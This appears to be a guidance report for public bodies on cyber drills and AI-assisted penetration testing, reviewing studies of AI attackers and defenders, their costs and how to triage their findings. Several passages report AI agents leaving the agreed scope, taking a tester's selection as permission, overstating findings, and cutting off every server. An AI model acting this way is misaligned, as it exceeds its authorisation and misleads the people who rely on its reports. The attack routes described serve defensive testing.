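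More disruptive actions need approval from someone more senior. The analyst could suspend a single account, the duty manager could shut off email for all 900 staff, and only the director or a deputy could take down the public portal.

A serious objection to approving isolation in advance is that a false alarm could cut off a working service, or an attacker who learned the trigger could set it off deliberately. This is a good reason to keep a person involved in the decision for ambulance dispatch, unless dispatchers can work without the system. Isolating the backup supplier by mistake would lose one night's backup, which is minor compared with the theft of every licence holder's records.

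Isolating systems can also do more damage than the attacker. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments, some AI defenders on the larger of two test networks kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. The experiments counted this as complete success, but in a real public-sector system it would be an outage. Two other defenders locked themselves out of machines they needed. Controllers should therefore record which services still work after each action, and staff should check that they can get back in, for example with an emergency administrator account whose password they keep offline.

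### Out-of-hours cover and backup communications

The licensing agency can hold its first drill on a weekday morning, when it is best able to respond, because people are still learning. A later drill should start in the evening or at a weekend, when only one analyst is on call. The controllers should log how many calls it takes to reach each person. If the director doesn't answer within ten minutes, the analyst should be able to call a deputy with the same authority.

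One person can't investigate an attack and make phone calls at the same time. A second on-call person could make the calls without technical skills, so adding one is cheaper than adding a second analyst. If the agency buys night monitoring from a company, that company should take part in the drill, because its contract may let it report an attack but not stop one. The drill should also include at least one shift change, because the next analyst needs to know which accounts the last one cancelled.

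Staff also need a communication channel the attacker can't read. An intruder with administrator rights in the agency's cloud may be able to follow the emails and chats staff use to plan their response. Something similar happened in one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* run. The defender changed all the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker signed in there, found a new administrator password in the logs and took over the network.

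During the drill, a controller can announce that e-mail and chat are compromised and time how long everyone takes to move to the backup channel. The backup could be a phone conference or a chat service with accounts separate from the agency's normal sign-in. Staff need the phone numbers on paper. They should also call back anyone who phones with an urgent instruction, because the caller may be the attacker.

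### Running services by hand and restoring them

Agencies may have to work without their systems for much longer than a drill lasts. FDD describes a Russian attack that took about 60 Ukrainian justice ministry databases offline for several days. The databases included records of births, marriages, deaths and property.

A short trial can still be used to estimate the backlog from a long outage. Suppose the licensing agency's staff process invented applications on paper for two hours and manage 12 an hour, compared with 40 on the computer. The backlog would grow by 28 an hour, or 1,120 over five eight-hour days. A director can weigh this figure against the risk of leaving the attacker connected. The trial should include typing the paper records into the restored system, since this can take longer than filling them in.

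Staff should rebuild the whole case-file system in a separate environment and time it, because restoring a single file doesn't show that the agency can restore a service. They also need to confirm that the backup predates the attacker's first action and that the attacker couldn't have altered it. Tampering is a real concern when the attacker came in through the backup supplier.

Recovery can also undo containment. In another of the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* runs, restarting the machines would have erased the firewall rules that kept the attacker out, and restoring a server often involves a restart. An agent that is still attacking during recovery will test for such mistakes.

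### What an active defender changes

The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range faced no defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacks on the same networks with and without a defender, which gives some idea of the difference one makes. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which is less capable than the models AISI tested. The defenders were also AI agents, so the results don't show how well human staff would do.

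On two simple networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are marker files hidden on the target machines:

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

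A defender protecting one machine made little difference on the larger network because the attacker could use the same weakness on other machines. A single defender with control of the whole network stopped the attack for $1.31 to $6.41 in computing costs. An on-call analyst who can isolate only one department's servers is in the same weak position as the defender on one machine.

The results were less clear on a more realistic company network of about 20 machines. Without a defender, the attacker took control of 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. When Opus 4.6 also played the defender, the attacker still won, but it needed 12 hours 9 minutes and took only six machines. When the defender was alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, the attacker took 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes.

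The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours, but Opus 4.6 did better because it changed the passwords the attacker was relying on. A drill that scored only detection time would have ranked the smaller model higher.

On a third network, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker failed to take over any machines against either defender. Strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-ins, already in place at the start, kept it out. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The smaller model never detected it.

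Without a defender, the attacker eventually took 16 machines on that network, but it needed about 48 hours over five sessions and had only three after the first four hours. The defended sessions, in which it took none, lasted less than seven hours, so a fair comparison uses an undefended figure closer to three than to 16.

The defenders also had a 30-minute head start, full network maps and administrator passwords. There were only a few runs, and some of the researchers work for the companies behind the range and the agents. The experiments are good evidence that a prepared defender can slow or stop an AI attacker, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An agency can measure the effect of its own defence by comparing how the agent does in an undefended test run with how it does in the drill.

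### How NATO's cyber defence centre has used AI

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn runs the largest live-fire cyber exercise, Locked Shields. According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in 2026. Sixteen teams spent two days defending the infrastructure of Berylia, a fictional ally, against about 8,000 attacks. The systems included power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system. Teams also had to handle legal questions, forensics, public communication and national-level decisions.

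CCDCOE mentioned AI only briefly, as one of the technologies that industry and academic partners helped bring into the exercise. Afterwards, a representative called AI a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, according to *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026). The centre's director said participants had shown strong skills in detecting and responding to attacks, according to *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026), which also names the three highest-scoring teams. None of these accounts gives response times or compares teams that used AI with teams that didn't, so the "force multiplier" remark is an informed opinion that gives planners no figure to use.

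CCDCOE's smaller exercise, Crossed Swords, trains people for offensive operations as well as defence. *Exercise Crossed Swords*, by Dall and Hladky, who directed the exercise, describes a modest AI experiment in 2025. Staff planned operations first without AI and then with openly available models on a server of limited power. The paper reports that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people hours, but that experts had to check the output for errors and gaps.

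The exercise went further in November 2026, when participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, according to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they did this in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and that the exercise emphasised keeping humans in charge.

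The published accounts of Crossed Swords don't describe which targets the AI agents attacked, how often they succeeded, how much people helped them or whether the defenders noticed. The exercise shows that a military exercise can include AI agents, but not yet how well they perform. A public body that wants to copy the format could ask its national cyber agency whether participants received a fuller report.

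### How drills mislead

Staff who know the date of a drill will watch their screens more closely, and some will postpone leave. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* describes exercises in which defenders learn about the systems in webinars beforehand. This is reasonable for training, but detection times will be shorter than in a real attack. An agency that wants a realistic figure can tell staff only that a drill will happen within the next two months. Senior management and the controllers should know the exact time.

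A noisy attacker also makes defenders look better at detection than they are. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still made thousands of sign-in attempts, and they warn that their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. Because an agent may be noisy even when told to be quiet, the controllers should compare its log with the noise setting in the attacker profile before they credit the team with detecting it.

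The attacker may also be too weak. As the attacker, alias2-mini captured no flags on any of eight simple networks, so a team facing it would have had a perfect record without doing anything. If the agent can't reach its goal in the undefended test run, the organisers need a stronger agent or more starting access.

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a real attack as part of the drill. Staff should treat every alert as real until a named controller confirms that the drill caused it. The controller can check the alert against the agent's log, but should answer only after the analyst has finished the review. Otherwise, analysts could call the controller instead of doing the detection work that the drill is meant to measure. If the alert isn't in the log, the controller stops the agent and uses an agreed phrase to announce a real incident.

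The confusion can also spread outside the agency. A supplier's helpdesk or a police unit that receives a convincing call about stolen records may start a real response, so staff should begin every outside call by saying it is an exercise.

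## Penetration testing live networks and cloud systems with AI agents

In a penetration test, the agent has to work on the systems themselves or on a close copy, whereas a drill can use a cyber range because it mainly tests people. Some penetration tests are assumed breach simulations, in which the tester starts inside the network, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. According to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), the tester in these simulations usually tries to become a domain administrator in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many office networks.

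### What an agent does well and badly at each stage

The tester starts by mapping the network. Agents are good at this repetitive work because they can follow up many results at once. In the Stanford study of ARTEMIS, one professional noticed a weak directory server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS started a sub-agent whenever a scan showed something interesting. The main risk is that large scans can slow down a critical system, much as a denial-of-service attack does, so the rules of engagement should cap the scanning rate.

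Next, the tester picks a weakness and tries to exploit it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied records of 200 failed attempts by five AI systems. In 42 per cent of them, the system had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or got a command wrong. In the other 58 per cent, it had everything it needed but managed the attack poorly. Some systems forgot a password they had found, some committed too early to one route, and others kept exploring and never attacked.

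In the third stage, the tester uses the first foothold to gain more permissions and reach other machines. A public body learns most from this stage about how far an intruder could get, but agents have struggled with it most because it takes many steps. Deng and colleagues found that better tools fixed 68 per cent of failures on web tasks of one to three steps. On a simulated Windows network that required five to ten steps, 79 per cent of failures remained whatever tools the agent had.

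Finally, the tester confirms the findings, writes the report and removes anything the test left behind. Agents write reports quickly but sometimes overstate what was found. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reported an account takeover when nobody had managed to reset the password or sign in. Another AI-assisted report gave the wrong machine as the source of stolen credentials. Clean-up is easy to forget, so the Stanford team's report template had a section for test accounts and other leftovers to delete. A public body can require the same list from whoever operates the agent.

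### Autonomous, steered and human testing

A public body can have its systems tested by an AI agent working alone, a person steering an agent, or a person working without AI. Yu and colleagues compared all three. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a simulated company network with one public-facing zone and three internal ones. The researchers also ran the same agent once by itself.

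| | Agent alone (one run) | Person steering the agent (20 people) | Person without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 22 | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average |
| Score, weighted by severity | 76 | 66 on average | 27 on average |
| Findings on the internal network | None | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people |
| Actions outside the agreed scope | 73 | 505 in total | 8 in total |

The agent working alone produced more valid findings than the average person in either group, but it never got beyond the public-facing zone because it kept finding faults in one web application. When a tester steering the same model told it to switch to another application, it then got into the internal network. A public body that paid per finding would have considered the agent alone the best value, although it never reached the most important systems.

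The testers' persistence also made a difference. One agent reported that it had no routes left to try, but its tester told it to look more widely, and it then broke into internal machines. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

Testers without AI together found 16 weaknesses that no AI-assisted tester reported, including one critical and ten of high severity. An unaided tester also had the highest score, 158, compared with 135 for the best AI-assisted tester. Twelve of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network got in through the same application, while two unaided testers got in through a network gateway that no AI-assisted tester managed to exploit. A public body that has used the same model for several tests should consider an unaided human, or at least a different model, for the next one.

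The biggest drawback of AI assistance was that testers left the agreed scope more often. Fifteen of the 20 AI-assisted testers did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI, though four of those 15 accounted for 87 per cent of the group's out-of-scope actions. In one case the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next target, the tester selected it, and the model treated the selection as permission. Having a person approve each step therefore won't keep a test in scope if that person doesn't check the scope, which is another reason to enforce the scope with a firewall.

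AI assistance also created more work for the expert reviewers, who had to examine 411 claimed findings from the AI-assisted group and 139 from the other group. They rejected 25.5 per cent of the AI-assisted group's claims and, judging by the study's averages, about 19 per cent of the other group's. Most of the extra work therefore came from the larger number of claims rather than a much higher error rate.

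The study used one network and one model, and a single autonomous run is weak evidence about what agents can do alone. A stronger model might well have reached the internal machines, given the Zero Energy results. The findings about scope and reviewing are more likely to hold as models improve, because neither problem came from a lack of hacking skill.

#### What testing firms do now

Most firms seem to use AI as an assistant. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey of 62 security firms in 19 countries by CREST, a body that accredits them. Of these firms, 69 per cent used AI in penetration testing, mostly for drafting reports, summarising and analysing data. Practitioners at a CREST roundtable were more cautious about using it for core testing or on production systems. The time saved doesn't automatically lower the price, because firms also have to pay for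 checking the output. Buyers offered an "AI-enabled" test should therefore ask which stages the AI will carry out.

CREST added an optional accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. The accreditation recognises responsible use of AI, so a buyer still needs evidence that the firm's agent can find serious weaknesses.

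### The Stanford study of ARTEMIS

In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of professional testers and AI agents on a working network, that of Stanford's computer science department. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested two versions of ARTEMIS and six other agent set-ups. Each person and agent started from the same kind of Linux machine with a student's account. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them open to the internet. The university already scanned it for vulnerabilities every month, so it was not an easy target.

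One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work and a mix of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to supervise it.

#### Safeguards

A researcher watched each agent's actions throughout, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. The observers had three independent ways to stop an agent: ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The rules prohibited contact with any system outside the listed sections, including suppliers' and cloud providers' systems. They also banned phishing and anything likely to cause an outage, damage data or lock people out of their accounts.

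No agent in the study left the scope, but the study had few runs and used older models, so it offers only modest reassurance to a public body planning a test now. The following July, Mythos 5 left the agreed scope in about one in five of AISI's runs.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows what could be found, but not whether the university would have caught the testers.

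#### How the score works

Each valid finding earned 1 to 10 points for how hard it was to detect, 1 to 10 for how hard it was to exploit, and further points for severity. Critical weaknesses earned 8 severity points, high 5, medium 3, low 2 and informational 1. If a tester confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points from the finding's score instead of adding them all.

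Four findings from the mixed-model ARTEMIS show the effect:

| Finding | Detection | Exploitation | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management systems with default passwords or none | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Complete user directory readable without signing in | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Settings of a smart-lighting controller open to anyone | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Flaw in the servers that look up internet addresses, confirmed only | 2 | −1.6 | 8 | 8.4 |

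The paper doesn't mark which findings a tester only confirmed, but counting the last finding and a report of outdated software as only confirmed gives exactly the published difficulty score of 41.2. Severity adds 54 points, from five critical, two high and two low findings, for a total of 95.2.

The lighting controller earned as many points as the user directory because it was harder to find and exploit. Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty to measure skill, but a public body should usually worry most about serious weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

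#### The ranking

Each extra valid finding normally raises the total, and a false report does not lower it. The last column below divides the total by the number of valid findings.

| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total | Per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 8.6 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 10.6 |
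| Person 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 11.3 |
| Person 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 6.6 |
| Person 5 | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 | 9.8 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 9.3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 8.9 |
| Person 8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 | 13.3 |
| Person 9 | 6 | 83% | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| Person 10 | 6 | 100% | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 6.5 |
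| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 9.7 |
| Person 6 | 4 | 75% | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 | 8.8 |
| Person 7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 8.5 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 5.9 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 4.9 |

Incalmo, Claude Code and MAPTA found nothing, the last two because they refused the task.

Person 1 came first with 13 valid findings but would rank tenth on points per finding, where Person 8 would lead with four findings. On severity alone, Person 4 would come first and Person 1 fourth. The mixed-model ARTEMIS ranks in the top three on all three measures, so its strong result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula.

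There are other reasons not to read too much into the exact rankings. Person 1 had studied the network from outside before receiving a machine, which gave them a head start. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the agent's software after analysing how Person 2 worked. If the second-placed ARTEMIS used that version, it benefited indirectly from a competitor's methods. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks.

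#### Costs and weaknesses

The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour in model fees and came seventh. The mixed-model version beat nine of the ten professionals but cost $59 an hour, close to the rate of about $60 that Lin and colleagues estimate for a professional tester, based on an average US salary. A sales pitch that quotes both "$18 an hour" and "better than nine in ten" is therefore describing two different versions.

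The model fees also exclude the cost of human supervision. With one observer at $60 an hour, the two versions would cost about $78 and $119 an hour. An agent is therefore most likely to save money where it needs less supervision, such as in a sealed staging environment.

Both versions of ARTEMIS made more false reports than most of the professionals. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook being sent back to a sign-in form for a successful login with a default password. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that let them control a Windows computer, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the page and moved on. Working from the command line helped with an old server, which both versions broke into. The professionals gave up on it because their browsers would not open its page.

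In later trials, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. It then found each at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing the opportunities. Staff can help by telling the tester which systems worry them, though they should also commission some runs without hints to see what an outsider would notice.

The professionals found 49 different weaknesses in total, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Even Person 1 reported only 13. A second tester with a different approach may therefore be worth more than extra hours from the first.

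### What has changed since 2025

The ARTEMIS ranking dates from 2025 and is little help in choosing which agent to buy now, because AI capabilities are growing quickly, according to two UK accounts. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gives AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities double every four months. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* cites a doubling time of roughly five months for the length of cyber operation that models can reliably complete alone. At five months per doubling, that length would have grown eightfold between September 2025, when the professionals were testing Stanford's network, and December 2026. This doesn't mean an agent would find eight times as many weaknesses.

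*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of the PentestGPT system on three practice machines. The newer one ran autonomously on Claude Opus 4.8 and broke into all three. The older one used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and needed a person to type its commands. It ran on ordinary university hardware with no provider's safeguards, and broke into only one machine but completed about half the steps on the other two. The model, software and degree of autonomy all differed, so the study can't show which of them caused the gap in results. Solutions to the practice machines are also public, so the models may have been trained on them.

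Two research teams agree that planning is a problem for AI agents but disagree about how much memory matters. Deng and colleagues found that forgetting earlier discoveries was the most common planning failure. Lovelace and colleagues gave the two systems they tested an extra memory of what they had already explored, and neither did better. In the failed runs they could review, the older system had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into an attack. Newer models can process more text at once, so forgetting may matter less than it did.

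Deng and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that fully autonomous penetration testing was still a long way off. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over the Zero Energy network in every run, so that conclusion looks out of date for networks without active defenders. Agents may also have become better at using graphical interfaces, as Lin and colleagues expected. A buyer can check this by asking the firm to demonstrate its agent on an administration page that works only in a browser.

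### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project to test the cloud platform that its own researchers use. AISI ran the tests on a staging copy of the platform with the same detection systems as the production version. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

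The team used three methods:

- Code review: a commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
- Autonomous probing: an agent attacked the staging environment by itself.
- Steered testing: a security researcher approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

Code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". But many of the flaws were less serious than the model rated them, and some were impossible to exploit. Others were deliberate design choices, or problems that another part of the code already prevented. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which flaws were real and serious, so this method took the most staff time. A public body with one such engineer should probably limit the review to a few important parts of the code.

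Autonomous probing and steered testing both found a serious fault in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

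Those figures exclude staff costs. Three specialists working for ten days at an assumed £500 a day each would cost £15,000, at least 15 times the token bill. A small authority therefore can't expect to repeat the exercise for £1,000 unless it already has staff with the right skills and time to spare.

The basic alerting system missed all of the agent's activity, but a more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour. It detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic leaving the staging environment. AISI doesn't report what share of the activity this system detected, or whether the alerts came early enough to stop the attack. Still, any public body whose staging environment has the same monitoring as its live one can test its alerts this way at little extra cost.

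AISI fixed the faults and judged that they applied equally to the production platform. It doesn't publish how many flaws it found or how many runs failed, so the £150 is the cost of one success, not a typical cost per weakness. Its staff also knew the platform and the models well, whereas an outside firm would need time to learn the system.

### How many runs to pay for

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating several runs of the same agent as one campaign and counting the distinct weaknesses they find together, because runs differ. Most of the researchers work for a security testing company, which may benefit from repeat testing, but the arithmetic supports their recommendation. If an agent has a 40 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness in each run, the chance of missing it is 60 per cent after one run, about 22 per cent after three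 and about 5 per cent after six.

The real benefit will be smaller if the runs tend to follow the same path, as many of the AI-assisted tests by Yu and colleagues did. Using a second model for some runs should help. Conde and colleagues also suggest recording when each weakness turns up. If nearly all appear in the first two hours, the public body can pay for shorter runs.

Happe and Cito ran assumed breach simulations on a practice network of five Windows machines, repeating each test until two runs in a row produced no new leads and no new compromised accounts. The slowest set-up needed six runs to reach that point. According to their replication report (2026), each run lasted up to two hours, and six runs with a pair of OpenAI models cost an average of about $23 each. Those models are now old, but this stopping rule still works with newer ones.

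Happe and Cito also advise rebuilding the practice network after every run, because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. Installing their network took two to three hours. A public body can plan for these rebuilds in a staging environment, but it can't rebuild its live network after every run.

### Live network or staging copy

The Stanford and AISI tests found different kinds of weakness. Many of those in the Stanford test came from forgotten or badly maintained equipment, such as old servers and devices with default passwords. Staging copies and cyber ranges usually leave out such equipment, so finding these weaknesses requires testing the live network. AISI found faults in the design and configuration of its platform, which were also present in the staging copy because AISI had built it to match.

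The choice therefore depends on how closely a copy can match the system and how much harm an agent could do to the original:

| System | Where to test | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that staff can rebuild from code | Staging copy | Autonomous agent, with a person steering some runs |
| Office network with many machines | Live network | Person steering an agent, with a firewall enforcing the scope |
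| Old server that staff can copy | Staging copy | Autonomous agent |
| Old server that nobody can copy | Live network, in quiet hours | Person without an agent |
| Ambulance dispatch or payments | Staging copy, then a few agreed checks on the live system | Agent on the copy, person on the live system |

A staging copy must be sealed off, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and it should have its own passwords and keys. If an agent finds a working credential for the live system there, a single firewall mistake would be enough to let it reach the real records.

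A public body can often use both. The fictional licensing agency could run the agent six times against its staging environment, rebuilding the environment after each run. If the agent finds a route from an ordinary staff account to the case files, a human tester checks whether the same permissions and settings exist on the live server, and stops before opening any records. The tester also spends two days steering an agent across the live office network to look for forgotten machines, with a cap on the scanning rate and an observer who can cut the connection.

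Staging copies also drift from the live system as staff change one and forget to update the other. Before the test, the agency should compare the accounts, permissions, software versions and firewall rules on both. If the live portal still has a contractor's account that the copy lacks, tests in staging can't show whether an intruder could use it, so the human tester should check it on the live system.

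## Checking the findings and judging what a result shows

When an AI agent finishes a penetration test, some of the weaknesses it reports won't be real. In the Stanford study, 45 per cent of the reports from one version of ARTEMIS were false. Checking the reports can easily take more staff time than running the test. The public body must also judge the result as a whole, because an agent that gets in on one run may fail on the next, and test conditions can make the attacker's job easier or harder than in a real attack.

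### From a raw report to a confirmed finding

Triage of an agent's reports has five steps:

1. Reproduce the result. A person who did not run the test follows the agent's recorded steps on a fresh copy of the system, with the same starting access. If the steps don't work, or the record is too vague to follow, the report stays unconfirmed.
2. Check for existing protections. A flaw in a web form may not matter if a filter in front of it already blocks the attack. The checker should test the protection, because it may not cover this particular route.
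3. Rate the severity in context. Models often attach labels such as "critical" without knowing who can reach the system or what it holds. The same flaw may be urgent on a public portal that leads to case files and minor on an internal page that shows the canteen menu.
4. Remove duplicates. If one repair would fix two reports, they describe the same weakness. A faulty sign-in component that appears on 30 web pages is one weakness in 30 places.
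5. Have a person decide. Someone who knows the system records whether the finding is real, how serious it is and why, and puts their name to the entry.

Grouping obvious duplicates before reproducing any findings usually saves time. Suppose the licensing agency's six runs produce 90 reports, and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all takes 180 hours, but if they fall into 30 groups, checking one from each group takes 60. The groups are provisional, because nobody knows whether one repair will fix a whole group until someone has found the cause.

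Checkers should also keep minor findings until they have considered them together. The serious fault in AISI's cloud platform was a chain of five steps, and someone who rated each step separately could have missed it. In that project, AISI sometimes passed a model's report to a second model for filtering, and its engineers then compared the findings with the code and the running system. Code alone may not show how staff have configured a service.

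### The UK government's hackathons

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), is the most detailed public account of AI triage across a government. GC3 is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2026 it ran weekly hackathons for a month, in which teams from nine government organisations, working with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, used advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in government code.

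The teams scanned only code that departments had already published. The UK government publishes new code by default, after extensive checks, so the teams could send it to model providers with little further review. Attackers can read the same code and run the same scans. But the teams did not test accounts, networks or staff during the hackathons, and code that departments keep private may contain different faults. GC3 plans to include private code in a second phase, which will make it harder to decide what a model provider may see.

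#### Three ways to build the pipeline

GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team ran each repository (a project's store of code) through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after finding a backup mechanism in place, so a model can do some of the checking for existing protections. But a member of the team still read every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

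Another team first ran conventional scanners, which produced a ranked list of possible faults. A model used the list as a starting point for reading the code, along with two standard catalogues of software weaknesses. Sub-agents then tried to combine separate faults into a complete attack, and a final stage checked whether each finding was viable.

A third group, from another department, turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude. This let different people check different repositories in the same way.

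GC3 does not publish the number of findings or false alarms from each pipeline, so there is no evidence on which was best. Each has a likely weakness. Six agents running on similar models may all make the same mistake, a scanner's ranking may lead the model to focus on familiar faults, and reusable instructions will repeat the original audit's omissions. A small authority should probably start with scanners, because they are cheap and give the same output each time they run on the same code.

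The centre concluded that the structure of the pipeline mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. The choice of model seemed to matter more in Zero Energy, where an older model always failed and its successors succeeded in every run they completed. But the tasks differ, because a code scan breaks the work into small pieces and people can supply the wider context, whereas an agent on a cyber range has to plan a long attack by itself. A public body can therefore use a cheaper model for code scanning, but shouldn't assume that one will do for a penetration test.

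#### What the teams found

The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an attacker skip a sign-in, read data or run code on a government system. Departments already knew about some of them and had other protections in place.

One critical finding shows why checkers need to test those protections. In a repository that supports an important digital service, an outsider could post a comment that made the project's automation run their code and perhaps reveal the project's secret keys. The project's protection against unknown contributors covered the code changes they proposed but not their comments. A checker who saw only that the protection was switched on might have dismissed the finding.

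According to GC3, agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them. Badly chosen targets waste tokens, and weak filtering leaves security teams with more findings to check. The teams kept the workload manageable by choosing targets carefully and filtering out low-confidence findings before a person saw them.

Press coverage can make a count like this sound more conclusive than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. GC3 itself says only that departments repaired every critical weakness and gave priority to the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. It does not say how many weaknesses they repaired, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

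### What a finding costs

The hackathons used £13,000 of tokens, so each of the 407 findings cost about £32. This is cheap, but it leaves out the people. If each finding takes two hours to check, which is an assumption and not a figure from GC3, the total is 814 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 20 weeks. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed time to check each finding | Total hours | Working weeks for one person |
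|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 204 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 814 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 3,256 | 81 |

If each finding took two hours to check, the nine organisations would need an average of about 90 hours each. With specialists at £500 for an eight-hour day, the rate assumed earlier for AISI's cloud test, checking all the findings would cost about £51,000, nearly four times the token bill. Including the checking would raise the cost per finding from £32 to about £157.

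Even this estimate may be too low, because it leaves out any reports the teams rejected before arriving at 407. GC3 doesn't say how many there were. If the teams rejected about a quarter, as the reviewers did with the AI-assisted testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, they had roughly 546 reports to check, or almost 1,100 hours of work. The 407 also include weaknesses that departments already knew about, so the checking time per new discovery was higher.

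The programme has since grown. Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that two pilots under the name Project Dromos scanned 548 repositories in 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings, about two and a half per repository. At two hours each, checking them would take one person about 68 weeks. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work. It has not broken the findings down by severity or department, so readers can tell little about how exposed the departments were from a headline such as iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). A public body that publishes a total should at least also state how many findings it confirmed and how many were critical.

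Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to ask what they want to achieve, and whether AI is the best way to do it, before they use a model to look for vulnerabilities. A small council may be limited by the hours its engineers can spare to check findings. If they have 40 hours and each finding takes two, they can check about 20, so the council should scan only its one or two most important services.

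### What repeated runs prove

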